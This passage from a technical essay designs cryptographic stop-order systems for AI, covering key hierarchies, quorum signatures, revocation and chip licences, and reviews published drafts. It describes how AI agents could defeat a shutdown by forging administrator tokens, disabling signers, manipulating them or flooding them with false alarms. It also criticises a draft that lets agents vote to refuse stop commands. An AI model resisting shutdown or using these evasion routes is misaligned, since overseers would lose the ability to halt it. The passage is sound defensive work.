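Today's controls are simpler. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates access control by cloud companies as ready to use, because they can already suspend accounts or refuse to run a model. Off-switches inside chips remain "largely theoretical". Cloud controls don't cover chips on a company's own premises, and customers can move to a provider in a country with looser rules.

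#### A stolen key and an anchor that nobody can change

If someone steals the authoriser's private key, they can sign unlimited licences, and the off-switch no longer works on any chip that trusts that key. The operator with 1,000 servers could install a new trust anchor by hand in a week, but the anchor in these chips is part of the circuit, so the only complete remedy is to replace the chips. Petrie builds the key in so that no one can change it, by accident or on purpose. A replaceable anchor would allow recovery from a theft, but attackers could try to change it too.

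Petrie proposes three defences: hardware security modules, a quorum of independent parties, and different keys for different batches of chips. Batching limits how many chips a stolen key can unlock. If a million chips used 100 keys, each key would unlock 10,000 chips, roughly the scale of misuse the design aims to prevent. But this helps only if the authoriser stores the keys separately.

A quorum works best if the chip itself enforces it. If a chip had five public keys built in and required signatures from three, a thief with one or two private keys could not unlock it. However, nobody could replace the stolen keys, so after two thefts, a third would defeat the switch for the rest of the chip's life.

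The number of licences makes it harder to keep the signing key offline. In one calculation, Petrie assumes a million chips with 1,000 blocks each and two licences per block per day, which comes to two billion licences a day, or about 23,000 a second. People can't sign at that rate in a key ceremony, so each party in the quorum would have to run an automatic signing service. The key built into the chip would then be both the trust anchor and an online key, which is what an offline root is meant to avoid.

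An offline root would be harder to add to these chips than to a server. The chip could trust the root and accept licences from an online key that the root had certified. But a block without a clock can't detect when that certification has expired, and a thief who has both the chips and the online key would withhold any revocation. The root would have to reapprove the online key on each chip periodically by signing a fresh random number from that chip. Petrie's paper doesn't include this second level of keys.

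### When the renewal service fails

The main objection to lapsing permissions is that a failure of the renewal service stops everything that depends on it. An attacker could cause this without any key by blocking renewals until the permissions lapse. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists a related open research question: how to prevent hackers or a misaligned AI from using an off-switch to shut down other AI systems.

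Deochake acknowledges that healthy agents would freeze after 40 seconds without heartbeats, and calls this unacceptable for critical work. Random losses matter much less, because an agent can miss several heartbeats before it loses access. In a simulation where one heartbeat in ten was lost, servers wrongly refused only 0.15% of requests. But an outage or an attack usually blocks many heartbeats in a row. In another simulation, agents passed heartbeats to other agents chosen at random. About 11% of agents never received any when each agent passed them to three others, but every agent received them when the number was raised to five.

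Deochake suggests three remedies. The parent can send heartbeats over several separate channels, which makes them harder to block. It can also sign some heartbeats in advance. Finally, servers can accept older heartbeats during a grace period. The last two remedies give legitimate agents more time but also delay a real stop. If the operator can accept a stop that takes ten minutes, it can add a grace period of 56 intervals to the original 40 seconds. Healthy agents would then survive an outage of more than nine minutes. Heartbeats signed in advance could be stolen before they are due, as could the stock of signed key sets for the internet's naming root.

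Several independent renewal services would also help, but the operator has to choose how many must agree. Suppose there are three:

| Rule | Failures that halt the system | Services that must refuse in order to stop it | Stolen keys that keep it running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any one can renew | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Any two must agree | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| All three must agree | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The middle rule looks like a reasonable compromise, since no single failure halts the system and no single stolen key keeps it running.

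Deochake argues that refusing access is the right default where a rogue agent could do irreversible harm. This argument is persuasive for an agent that writes software, since an hour's pause does little harm. It is less persuasive for an agent that controls hospital equipment or a chemical plant, where a sudden halt could injure someone. For such agents, expiry could remove powers in stages or hand control to a simpler program, instead of cutting the agent off at once.

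For chips, Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with satellite links or couriers as a backup. Chips could then keep running through most network failures, but the licences would lapse too slowly for an emergency like the July attack. They are better suited to chips that someone has stolen or hidden. Losing the licence keys would be worse than a long outage, because every chip would stop for good once its allowance ran out. Petrie therefore recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in several places, although each backup adds a place where they could be stolen.

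## A key hierarchy for AI stop orders, worked through

The operator with 1,000 servers can build a stop-order system from parts that already work elsewhere. The design below is an illustration, and all its numbers are assumptions.

The operator, its cloud provider, a security company, an independent evaluator and a regulator act as signers. Each has one online key and someone on call at all hours. Any two signers together can halt a named AI system for up to 72 hours. They can't restart it, extend the halt or appoint new keys.

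| Key | Location | Who must agree | What it may sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | Offline, at two guarded sites | Three of five root holders, within 48 hours | Delegations and revocations |
| Online (five) | In an HSM at each signer | Any two signers | Stop orders for one named system, up to 72 hours |
| Decision | Created and destroyed at a key ceremony | The same three root holders | One resume order or one extension |

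The root holders meet every quarter and sign delegations for the next 120 days. If they have to postpone a signing ceremony, they have about four weeks to hold it before the signers run out of valid keys. They also meet within 48 hours of any stop. If they decide to end or extend the stop, they certify a decision key, use it to sign one order, and then destroy the key.

The 72-hour limit gives the root holders 48 hours to meet and 24 to study the evidence. Lido similarly based the length of its pauses on the time its voters need. After 72 hours, the servers allow the model to run again, but nothing starts it automatically. An operator that agrees with the stop can leave the model off.

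The limit is weaker if the operator disagrees with the stop, or if an agent has obtained the operator's login. For a very dangerous model, the root holders could instead issue delegations under which a stop lasts until they rule on it. Someone who stole two keys could then halt the model until the root holders could meet.

### The order and the checks

| Field | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Model M, with all its saved versions and derivatives | Names the system to halt |
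| Scope | All activity on all servers | Limits the halt to part of the system if necessary |
| Serial numbers | Cloud provider 12, evaluator 31 | Prevent replay |
| Issue time | 3 March, 02:14 | Shows whether the order came before or after a resume order |
| End time | 6 March, 02:14 | Limits the halt |
| Delegations | One for each of the two signers | Prove that the signers have authority |

The target covers saved versions because OpenAI overlooked one in July. If a server can't determine which of its jobs are in scope, it halts everything belonging to the target. Each signer signs the shared fields together with its own next serial number, so the two signers don't have to agree on a number during an emergency.

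When an order arrives, the verifier on each server works through these checks:

1. The target and scope cover something that this server runs.
2. The order contains delegations for two different signers, and the root's signature on each matches the trust anchor.
3. Each delegation is within its validity period, is no longer than the permitted maximum and is not on the server's list of revocations.
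4. Each delegation allows stop orders for this target.
5. Both signers' signatures match the order.
6. Each serial number is higher than the last one accepted under that delegation, and the issue time is later than the last resume order for this target.
7. The end time is in the future, but by no more than 72 hours.
8. The server adds up how long signers have halted this target since the root holders last made a decision about it. If the new halt would take the total past 72 hours, the server shortens it.

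If the order passes, the server halts the target, stores the serial numbers and reports the order to all five signers. It stores the numbers only after the order passes so that a thief with one key can't use them up with orders that fail.

The second check prevents one signer from counting twice. *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty* (Fernandez, 2026) applies the same rule to people who approve the restart of a halted agent. Its verifier also rejects approvals that are too old. This is sensible for a restart, but a stop order should still work if an attacker delays it by an hour, so the server accepts it until its end time.

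If the revocation list in the third check is out of date, the server still accepts stop orders but refuses resume orders, so an attacker can't prevent a stop by blocking the list. In *Mandato* (2026), a scheme for controlling AI agents with signed permissions, the checkpoint refuses an agent's action when its list is out of date. Refusing is safe there because it keeps the agent from acting.

A thief could also try to use one stop order to shorten another. Suppose two signers halt the model for 72 hours, and a thief with two other keys sends a newer order that ends in one minute. If the newer order replaced the older one, the thief would have lifted the halt without the authority to do so. The server therefore keeps the target halted until the latest end time of all the orders it has accepted. The last check uses a running total instead of allowing each target only one stop between root decisions,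 because a thief could use up that stop with a one-minute halt.

### Five and a half minutes

| Step | Online keys | Root key only |
|---|---|---|
| Two signers decide | 3 minutes | 3 minutes |
| Signing | 1 minute | 48 hours |
| Delivery | Up to 1 minute | Up to 1 minute |
| Enforcement | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Total | 5.5 minutes | 48 hours 4.5 minutes |

The online route meets the ten-minute target suggested by the July attack, with 4.5 minutes to spare. This timing starts when the signers receive an alert, so it excludes the time needed to detect the problem.

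AEGIS's *Revocation and Kill-Switch Semantics* (2026), a draft set of rules for controlling AI agents, is stricter about the last two steps, allowing at most 60 seconds from the command until every checkpoint enforces it, compared with 90 in the illustration. A company that runs all its checkpoints in one data centre could probably meet this limit, but it would be harder to meet with servers that fetch their orders once a minute.

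Three minutes is a short time to persuade a second organisation, so monitoring software would have to send each alert to all five signers at once, with enough evidence for an outsider to judge it. A regulator's duty officer who can't see the logs can only trust the first signer or refuse. The signers would also need to agree beforehand which kinds of evidence justify a stop.

### How many signatures to require

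Suppose each signer is reachable in an emergency with probability 0.9, and a thief obtains each signer's key in a given year with probability 0.02. If these events are independent, the probability that at least k of the five occur is the sum, for j from k to 5, of

C(5, j) × p^j × (1 − p)^(5 − j)

where C(5, j) is the number of ways to choose j signers out of five, and p is 0.9 or 0.02. For two reachable signers, this comes to 1 − 0.1^5 − 5 × 0.9 × 0.1^4, or 0.99954.

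| Signatures required | Enough signers are reachable | A thief has enough keys |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.99999 | 0.096 |
| Two | 0.99954 | 0.0038 |
| Three | 0.99144 | 0.00008 |

The best row depends on how much harm a blocked stop does compared with a forged one. Suppose one genuine emergency occurs each year and a thief always uses stolen keys. Requiring two signatures instead of one prevents about 0.092 forged stops a year and adds 0.00045 blocked ones, which is worthwhile unless a blocked stop does more than about 205 times the harm of a forged one. Requiring three instead of two prevents another 0.0038 forged stops a year but adds 0.0081 blocked ones, which is worthwhile only if a forged stop does more than about twice the harm of a blocked one.

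Two signatures therefore suit a wide range of cases. But if a model could cause a catastrophe, a blocked stop might well be thousands of times worse than two days of lost work, and a single signature would then be the better choice. The operator would have to accept about one forged stop every ten years from theft alone, plus any halts caused by a mistaken or bribed signer.

#### Shared suppliers

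These probabilities are too optimistic if the signers share a weakness. Suppose all five use the same model of HSM, and there is a 1% chance each year that someone finds a flaw exposing the keys in every unit. The chance that a thief has two keys rises from 0.38% to 1.4%, and the chance of three from 0.008% to 1.0%. The third signature then adds very little protection, because one flaw exposes all five keys. The 2024 flaw in some of the tokens used by Sigstore's root holders was of this kind, although an attacker would have needed physical possession of each token.

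Availability has the same weakness. If all the signers log in through one company's service, and that service has a 1% chance of being down during an emergency, the chance that fewer than two can sign rises from 0.05% to about 1%. An AI incident could itself cause the outage, since agents that break into a cloud company may damage services the signers depend on.

*Agent Identity, Trust and Lifecycle Protocol (AITLP)* (Larsson, 2026) requires two authorisations from different branches of the organisation's hierarchy for important decisions by an agent. This is one of the few published rules about independence between approvers. If nobody answers in time, the request goes to someone more senior rather than being approved by default. Separate branches protect against one manager putting pressure on both approvers, but the branches may share a phone system, a login service and an HSM supplier.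 The five signers should therefore use different equipment and software, and have at least two ways to reach one another.

### A thief with two keys

Suppose a thief obtains two signers' online keys at 02:00 on the fourth day of their delegations, and uses them to halt the model at 08:00. The servers report the order to all five signers. The two whose keys were stolen see an order in their name that they never signed, so they detect the theft six hours after it happened and call the root holders.

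With 14-day delegations, the root holders revoke the two keys 48 hours later, and the revocation reaches the servers within about a minute. The exposure window is about 54 hours. If the thief had stayed quiet and nobody had noticed, the keys would have worked for another 11 days.

With one-day delegations, the window is at most 24 hours, and 22 hours in this example. At each quarterly ceremony, the root holders sign 120 delegations for each signer, each for a different key and a different day. The signer stores the private keys on an offline device and moves one key and its delegation to the online HSM each midnight. The stolen keys expire at the next midnight, with no ceremony needed.

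This works only if each delegation certifies a fresh key. If all 120 certified the same one, the thief could wait for the next delegation every night, and the window would return to 54 hours. It also fails if the later private keys are on the machine the thief has broken into, or if the thief still has access when the next key arrives. The two signers have to set up clean machines before midnight or leave the next key in the safe.

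Daily keys add some risk of a blocked stop, because someone may forget to change a key. If one signer has no valid key, the chance that at least two of the other four are reachable is still 0.9963. If all five signers rely on the same automatic program to change their keys, one fault could leave nobody able to stop the model.

#### What the window leaves out

The outage can last longer than the exposure window, which is how long the thief can sign. In this example, the model stays halted from 08:00 until the root holders meet two days later, whether the delegations last one day or 14. If the root holders can't meet, it stays halted for 72 hours. The thief can also halt every other system that the delegations name, so each delegation should name as few systems as possible.

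An operator that can't tolerate a two-day outage could have the root certify a set of resume keys in advance. Five people might each keep one on an offline token, and three of them would have to sign to restart the model. They could probably act within hours, as Sigstore's key holders can. But someone who stole three tokens could restart a model that the signers had halted for good reason.

#### A separate revocation key

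With 14-day delegations, the window is long mainly because revocation has to wait for the root holders. The root could instead certify a revocation key that can only cancel online keys and that someone can reach within an hour.

| Delegations | Revoked by | Noticed after 6 hours | Never noticed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Root key | 54 hours | 11 days |
| 14 days | Revocation key | 7 hours | 11 days |
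| One day | No revocation needed | 22 hours | 22 hours |
| One day | Revocation key | 7 hours | 22 hours |

However, a thief with the revocation key can cancel all five online keys. Nobody could then halt the model until the root holders met, 48 hours later. If this key is as easy to steal as an online key, there is a 2% chance of that happening in a year, compared with a 0.05% chance that too few signers are reachable in an emergency. The thief could also choose when to cancel the keys, which makes the revocation key attractive to anyone who wants the model to keep running.

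The operator can limit this danger by having servers accept at most two cancellations from the revocation key until the root holders meet. Two cancellations are enough to respond to a theft like the one above, and they leave three signers. The chance of reaching at least two of those three is 0.972.

A simpler method is to let each signer cancel its own key by signing the cancellation with that key, as the DNS root's operators do. This method fails if the intruder has locked the signer out of its HSM. A thief with four keys could still cancel all four and block every stop.

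With daily keys, a revocation key adds little protection. If a key is stolen at a random time of day and someone notices after six hours, revocation cuts the average time the thief can use it from 12 hours to 6. That benefit probably doesn't justify adding a key that can disable the whole stop system, especially if signers can cancel their own keys.

A revocation must not lift a halt already in force, whichever key signs the revocation. Fernandez's Agent Control Protocol rejects permissions signed with a revoked key, even those signed before the key was stolen. If servers treated stop orders the same way, someone could restart a model by revoking the keys of the two signers who had halted it.

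### What the split limits

A forged stop requires two stolen keys, affects only the named system, and ends after at most 72 hours. The thief also needs new keys after each midnight. Dividing authority between the root and the online keys therefore limits the harm from a forged stop well, although it can't prevent the first halt. Where a sudden halt could injure someone, a stop order should hand control to a simpler program, as would happen when a permission lapses.

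The split helps less with blocked stop orders. It cuts the wait from two days to minutes, and an attacker would have to disable four of the five signers to keep them from acting. But it doesn't help an order get through a network that an attacker controls. For that, the servers need signed status statements that expire within minutes, or a permission that lapses unless renewed. The split also adds ways to fail that a single key doesn't have, such as an expired delegation or a second signer who isn't convinced.

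A long closure of the root sites would also block stop orders. If the sites closed for three weeks on the day a quarterly ceremony was due, the signers' keys would still be valid for about a week after the sites reopened. If the sites closed for six weeks, nobody could sign a stop order for almost two weeks. The root holders could sign keys further ahead, as IANA did in 2020, but each signer would then have more private keys to guard.

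The design protects most strongly against a forged resume order, because even someone who steals all five online keys can't sign one. An attacker could still end the stop early by setting a server's clock forward, unless the server measures the halt with a separate timer. An attacker could also keep the root key holders from meeting for three days, perhaps with only a false fire alarm at each site and some cancelled flights.

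The root holders could still sign a resume order too readily, since Perez found that existing rules give them little guidance. Fernandez proposes a record that would help. It contains the cause of the halt, a fingerprint of the agent's activity log, and each signer's decision, reasons and scope. Changing any part of the record invalidates the signatures, so nobody can later claim to have approved a restart on different evidence.

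Fernandez also tested whether a thief with only one key could trigger a restart that requires two signatures. The software rejected all 2,000 attempts. This shows that the program counts signatures correctly, but it doesn't measure how hard it would be to steal a second key. The basic version of the scheme needs only one signature, and Fernandez states that it isn't meant to protect against stolen keys.

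### Published designs

No adopted standard appears to specify this way of signing AI stop orders, but two proposals from 2026 come close. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anyone can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. As individual submissions, they have no official standing, and each lapses after six months unless its author renews it.

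*AI Governance and Accountability Protocol (AIGA)* (Aylward, 2026) proposes regional authorities that certify AI agents and can shut them down. The authorities' keys are in online HSMs under an offline root. The draft was due to expire on 30 July 2026. *The Covenant* (Howlett, 2026) proposes a hierarchy of governments, companies and users, each of which can stop the agents below it. That draft runs until 10 December 2026.

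| | Illustration | Aylward | Howlett |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root key | Offline, three of five holders | Offline | Offline, several people must approve |
| Life of the keys that sign stops | 1 or 14 days | Not stated | 1 to 3 years |
| Signatures on a stop | Two | One, or several regions for a whole fleet | One |
| Longest stop | 72 hours | Not stated | No limit |
| Who can resume | The root holders | The authority, which can also stop | The issuer of the stop, or a higher authority |

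In both drafts, the body that can stop an agent can also restart it, so anyone who stole that body's key could undo a genuine stop. Aylward does require a signed token before any agent restarts, and the token can impose conditions such as a software repair. The root holders in the illustration could add similar conditions to a resume order.

The keys in Howlett's draft are long-lived, so recovery depends on someone noticing a theft. If the root holders there also needed 48 hours to meet, the exposure window would be 54 hours if the theft was noticed after six hours, but up to three years if nobody noticed it. The example stop orders contain a target, a reason, a time and a signature, but no serial number, and the expiry field can be empty. Unless receivers compare the times of stop and resume orders, someone could record a stop order with no expiry and send it again after the agents had resumed.

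One of Howlett's examples has a more serious problem. In it, a user suspends some agents with an order signed by a session key, a type of key that the draft's list assigns to the running AI process. If receivers also accepted resume orders signed with a session key, an agent might be able to restart itself. This may be a mistake in an early draft, since Howlett otherwise insists on keeping AI processes away from the keys that govern them.

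Howlett's orders have a useful field, missing from the illustration, that sets one of three levels: suspend the agent and save its state, end the session, or halt everything immediately. Saving the state would help investigators, but an immediate halt is safer if the agent could use the extra seconds to do harm.

Aylward also lets the most powerful agents refuse a valid shutdown command that seems abnormal, such as one that would shut down a hospital. The agents vote, and if more than 75% reject the command, they ignore it, restrict themselves to a few safe operations and alert a board of human reviewers. The vote is meant to protect against a stolen or misused authority key. However, copies of one model are likely to vote alike, so the vote adds little independent judgment, and a fleet disposed to keep running could vote down a genuine stop order. The two-signer rule and the 72-hour limit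 also guard against a stolen or misused key, without relying on the agents' votes.

The AEGIS rules recommend that a senior person confirm a stop, because an attacker who could trigger one could shut down legitimate agents. The example command names the person who authorised it but has no field for a signature. The surrounding system might authenticate that person in another way, but a server that received the command through several other machines could not check the authorisation independently.

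### Three objections

A company can already halt its own model with ordinary administrator access, as OpenAI did in July. If it runs the model only in its own data centre, it could require two administrators to approve each halt and get much of the benefit of signed orders without new keys. Signed orders are more useful when the receiver doesn't work for the sender. A cloud provider or a customer with its own copy of the model needs to check that an order is genuine, and may have only minutes to do so.

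Anyone with administrator access can usually also restart the system. In July the agents forged an administrator's token, and such a token might have let them reverse a halt. The split prevents this only if administrators can't alter or delete the verifier, for example because the cloud provider runs it.

Another objection is that signing is rarely the slowest step. This was true in July, when OpenAI took more than eight days to notice the attack, so a 48-hour ceremony would have lengthened the time to the first halted run by only about a quarter. But once an alert reaches two signers who can decide in three minutes, the same ceremony accounts for 99.8% of the remaining time. An operator with poor monitoring should therefore improve its monitoring before paying five organisations to keep someone on call.

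The third objection is that a capable AI might reach the online signers. Perez warns that such a system could act strategically to evade an attempt to stop it. Stolen online keys would do little for an AI trying to keep running, because they can't sign a resume order. The AI could use them to halt other systems, including those that monitor it. It would gain more by disabling four signers, or by taking over their machines so that they appeared to sign but sent nothing.

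*Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) describes one defence, a hardware key store that opens sessions only with components registered in advance. In that scheme the agents are registered, because they need signatures for their work. No agent needs to use a stop key, so a signer can leave them all off the list. An AI that took over a registered machine could still send requests from it, so the HSM should sign only after a person has read the target on the device's own screen and pressed a button.

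A button doesn't help if the AI persuades the person not to press it, or floods the signers with false alarms until they stop responding. Stop orders also can't work on a computer without a verifier. According to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025), shutting down AI systems is fairly straightforward while they remain in data centres, but much harder once they have spread to personal computers. The authorities would first have to find those machines, for example by tracing their internet addresses.
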